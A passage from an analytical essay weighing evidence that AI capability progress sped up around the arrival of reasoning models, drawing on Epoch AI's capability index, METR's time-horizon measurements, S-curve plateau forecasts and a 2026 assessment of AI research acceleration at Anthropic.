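The method partly explains the April date. The two lines had to meet, so the fit could not represent a jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, the best continuous line would have to start bending some months earlier to reach the higher level in time. For example, the separate line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the one for conventional models in early February 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market. A break in April is therefore about what this method should find if the real change was a jump in September.

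But conventional models also seem to have sped up before o1. Their best score rose by only about three points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, or 11 a year. The average over the whole period was six points a year. If the true rate was 11 by late 2024, o1-mini's lead over Claude equaled about seven months of progress instead of a year, and the later rate of 14 was only slightly faster.

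That calculation depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is very uncertain. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, more than four points below the March version. If the March score is too high by that amount, conventional models gained a little over six points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and accelerated less afterward.

Some acceleration before September 2024 would not be surprising, because developers could already use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek had published its GRPO method early that year. In its April study, Epoch AI notes that the label "reasoning" covers several changes, including heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and long chains of thought. Because these arrived within a few months of one another, a trend line can't separate their effects.

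### METR's time horizons

When Epoch AI applied its two-line method to METR's time horizons, it put the break in October 2024, a month after o1-preview, with growth 40% faster from then on. This date fits the reasoning models better than April does. But the estimates in Epoch AI's table don't jump suddenly in September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still a conventional model, reached 30 minutes. The reasoning models took a clear lead later, with 39 minutes for o1, 56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 91 for o3. On long tasks, which are mostly programming, the change looks more like a gradual steepening than the leap on the AIME.

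METR (2026) revised its measure in January, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling times, in days, changed as follows.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so both figures for the whole period use their original estimates. A doubling time of 196 days means that horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with sevenfold at 131 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. On both sets of tasks, growth is faster when the data begin later, as expected if progress sped up.

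The speed of growth still depends on which tasks METR uses. Under the revised set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Together, those changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Long tasks also remain hard to calibrate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

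ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much those human times matter. He reran the analysis allowing for the uncertainty in each task's human time, including tasks that some or all of the human testers had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is less of a problem for a test of acceleration, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with difficulty could change the slope, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its ablest testers, but he did not have the data to check this.

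Ryan Greenblatt, whose GPT-4o method had done well on ARC-AGI-1, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than before. He had seen good arguments for much faster progress that year, with eight-hour horizons by August, and was struck that a large increase in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps.

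### Smooth curves and a forecast plateau

Smoothly accelerating curves, with no break, also fit the data. In Epoch AI's April study, several did well on each individual measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The earlier two-line analysis had not tried a smooth exponential.

These smooth curves still imply that progress sped up, so they do not support one constant trend. They do weaken the claim that reasoning models caused the change at a particular date. The best reply is to compare models released at about the same time, which shows that the kind of model mattered as well as the date. The reasoning model scored four to six points higher in both available pairs, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two Qwen models of July 2025. If a general acceleration had lifted all of AI smoothly, the models in each pair should have scored about the same.

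The choice of curve matters much more for forecasts. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025.

They also proposed a model with separate parts for base and reasoning ability, in which a model's time horizon is

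*h* = *γ*₁ × *B*(*t*) × (1 + *γ*₂ × *R*(*t*)).

*B* is an S-curve for the base model's abilities, and *R* is an S-curve for what reasoning adds, which is zero for a conventional model. Because the parts multiply, reasoning can keep the total rising quickly while the base levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of such S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate, and flattens once the last curve has passed its inflection point. In their fit, *B* reached its inflection point in November 2024 and *R* would reach its own in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, unless there was another breakthrough.

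If reasoning ability follows an S-curve, o1's effect will look like a change of slope while the curve is steep but turn out to be a large, slow level shift once the curve flattens. No test on data from the steep part can therefore show whether o1 brought a level shift or a slope change.

The evidence for the plateau was thin, however. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so these figures depend almost entirely on the latest and longest horizons. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which count a 10% miss equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested every curve only on the data used to fit it.

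A simple S-curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when models had horizons of about 100 minutes, also implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. That prediction already looked doubtful when they wrote, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, was 289 minutes on the original tasks. The uncertainty range, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, is too wide for this estimate to refute the curve by itself. But by November 2026 the levelling-off forecast for the summer had not appeared. METR had updated its chart and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

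### How few data points there are

All of these tests rest on a small number of record-setting models. The two-line analysis had 17 data points, and the split has 23. Epoch AI noted in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Because GPT-4 was the only record-holder during that year, the early slope is poorly determined.

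Data from before 2023 are weaker still, because few of the tests in use today existed then. GPT-3.5's ECI score of 118.6 has a 90% interval from 104 to 122. Epoch AI warned readers to be cautious with these early estimates. Its conclusions barely changed when it left them out, though the old rate fell from 8.3 points a year to about six. The split by model type uses no data from before 2023.

To measure how often an analysis like this raises a false alarm, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose abilities improved at a constant rate. Their detector found an "acceleration" in the simulated scores 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the detector caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. In the actual data, they found a break in April 2024, after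 which growth was 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of two.

They also extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. Epoch AI's split, by contrast, puts the later rate at more than double the earlier one. The results differ partly because of which earlier models define the trend. The timing also matches a known change in how developers train models, so the case for a break is stronger than any one of these tests alone would make it. Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizons adds less evidence than it seems to, because Ho and colleagues could predict most of the variation in time horizons from a model's capability score.

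### Tests with easily checked answers

Epoch AI also cautioned that the measures showing faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have concentrated on these areas, where checkable answers suit reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks without a clear right answer may not have sped up as much, or at all.

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined abilities that matter for AI research and included more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. In one task, as Newsroom America reports, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models were still improving quickly on tasks with checkable results but were weaker on tasks that required judgment.

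This narrows the claim of a break without refuting it. The claim was originally based on four tests (AIME, GPQA, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath), all with answers that a program can check. A break on checkable problems is therefore enough to explain the jumps, but it does not show that AI improved as quickly in general. Weak results on judgment in late 2026 do not rule out an acceleration in judgment, because nobody has comparable scores going back to 2023.

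### A possible second acceleration

The newest analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns a later change. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the earlier rate was that of March 2024 to October 2025, so a doubling would come on top of the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to 2024.

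The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement since October 2025 was an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely adapted to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

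Epoch AI's table allows a rough check of the figure for all developers. The best ECI score rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a ratio that is also 1.4. But no model had beaten Fable 5 by September 1, and extending the second period 12 weeks to that date lowers its rate to 13.5 points a year, which almost eliminates the acceleration. The result depends this much on the end date because new records are so far apart.

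METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since o1 averages two periods with different causes, and the reasoning models explain only part of it.
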